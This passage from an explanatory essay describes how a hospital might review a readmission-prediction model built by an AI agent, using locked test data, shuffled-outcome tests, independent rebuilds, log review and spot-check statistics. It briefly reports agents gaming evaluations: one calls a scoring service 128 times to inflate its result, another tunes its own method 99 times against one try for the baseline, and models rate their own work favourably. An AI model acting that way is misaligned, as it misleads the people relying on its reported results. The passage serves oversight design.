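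The agent that wrote the analysis should also not review it in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate their own work more favourably in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one.

The benefit of adding a different model is less clear. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text, generated by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Another weakness in the evidence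 is that the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output. Song also excluded one set because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

Adding a person to a review brings more varied criticisms than adding another AI model. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review. The best AI reviewer scored higher overall than the top-rated human on each paper, but AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods and lost track of material spread over many files. For the readmission model, one strong AI reviewer and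 one ward nurse are likely to find more problems together than two AI reviewers would.

### A review of the readmission model, in order

Suppose the hospital starts again and wants a review that uses these methods. Their order matters because an early mistake makes the later checks worthless, and because the analyst should settle the main choices before she sees a score she would like to keep.

**The question and the prediction time.** Before the agent writes any code, the analyst and the nurses write down what counts as a readmission. They exclude planned chemotherapy, decide what to do about patients who die at home, and state that day 30 counts. They also write that the model will run at discharge and may use nothing recorded later. Only this step can catch a wrong target, because every later check takes the definition as given. Stating the prediction time also prevents many leaks, since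 newer agents mostly obey a stated time but may not think of one themselves.

**The first gate is a review of the proposed features.** The agent proposes its features without fitting a model. For each one, the analyst writes down the facts described earlier, such as its unit, its missing-value codes and when staff record it. This catches the 999s in the sodium column and the count of follow-up calls, and software can do part of the checking by comparing dates. If the nurses read the list too, they may notice that it has nothing about help at home. The analyst then decides whether the agent may continue. This review is a good place for her to spend most of her time.

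**Locking the test data.** The old test stays are no longer suitable because the agent and the analyst have both seen scores from them. Someone else puts 2,000 more recent stays in a folder that the agent can't open, leaving out patients discharged in the past 30 days because their outcomes aren't known yet. The finished model is scored on these stays once. The lock catches overfitting from repeated use of the test data and keeps values that the agent computed from test patients out of training. Blocking access is more reliable than telling the agent not to look, given that one agent called a scoring service 128 times to improve its result. The lock won't expose the follow-up calls if the locked records contain them too.

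In a **shuffled-outcome test**, the analyst randomly reassigns the readmissions among only the 10,000 original stays and has the whole analysis rerun, from feature selection to the validation score. The features no longer predict readmission, so the AUC should be close to 0.5. If the agent selects features before splitting the data, or replaces postcodes with readmission rates that include the validation stays, the AUC will still be too high.

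She has to allow for chance. For a model with no ability to predict, the standard error of the AUC is

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

where m and n are the numbers of stays with and without a readmission. With 200 and 1,800 validation stays, this is about 0.022, so a single shuffled score of 0.53 is no cause for alarm. An average of 0.53 over twenty shuffles would be, since its standard error is only about 0.005. The excess might come from a leak or from the agent trying many models and keeping the best validation score. In either case, the original validation score is too flattering.

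Shuffling the outcomes doesn't reveal the problem with the follow-up calls, because it breaks the link between the calls and readmission, as it does for every other variable. It also doesn't reveal repeated patients or duplicated rows, because two copies of a row will usually receive unrelated outcomes.

**A colleague rebuilds one result independently.** The analyst picks a number that much of the analysis depends on, such as the count of eligible stays and readmissions, and gives the colleague the written definitions and the original records, but not the agent's code. If the colleague counts 10,000 stays and the agent's table has 9,400, they can look for the missing 600 and may find that an inner join dropped the patients without a blood test. This step catches errors in carrying out the plan, including a "<" where the definition needs "≤".

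A second agent could do the rebuilding more cheaply, but it might make the same mistake. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by running 48 programs on a million inputs. Various agents had written the programs from one specification, a missile-defence task from a well-known 1986 experiment. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The programs people wrote in 1986 had also failed together, partly because the programmers read ambiguous passages the same way, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).

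Still, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. A second agent is therefore useful for finding slips, but the definitions from the first step have to resolve ambiguity. If the request doesn't mention planned chemotherapy, both agents may count it, and their agreement will be little evidence that the count is right.

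**Reading the log of attempts** can catch unfair comparisons and results chosen from many attempts. The log should contain every model the agent fitted, the data it used for scoring, and any change it made after seeing a score. In one task used by Sun and colleagues, the agent tried 99 settings for a new method and one for the old, then had to say which method was better. An AI reviewer can search a long log for such cases, and the analyst can compare the log with the usage records to find sessions that nobody sent her. When the agent estimates an effect, such as that of home nursing, replaying the agent can measure how much the results influenced its choice.

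The second gate comes here. The analyst looks at the model's score on the locked test data and decides whether the nurses may use the model. If she sends the work back because she dislikes the score, she needs new test data. If she sends it back because of a fault, she should repeat the shuffle and the independent count after the repair, since the repair can introduce a new fault.

### What a spot check can establish

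The hospital will not repeat this review for every monthly chart. It might check a random sample instead. Suppose the analyst examines 30 of the agent's outputs and finds no errors. If a share p of all outputs is wrong and she detects a share d of the errors, the chance of finding nothing in n outputs is (1 − pd)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on the error rate:

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

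If she detects every error, 30 clean outputs give an upper bound of 9.5% on the agent's error rate. If she detects only 40% of errors, about the share of silent defects that programmers caught, the bound is 24%. To rule out an error rate above 5%, she would need 59 clean outputs with perfect detection and 149 with a detection rate of 40%.

These bounds apply only to a random sample, not to examples the agent chooses or the ones the analyst finds easiest to read. They also require errors in different outputs to be independent. Checking 30 charts that all use the same definition of a "stay" is closer to testing that definition once than to testing the agent 30 times.

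A random sample can also easily miss rare but important work. If 2% of the agent's outputs affect which patients receive care, a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The hospital should therefore apply the rule for when a check is worth doing, review every one of those outputs, and randomly sample the rest.
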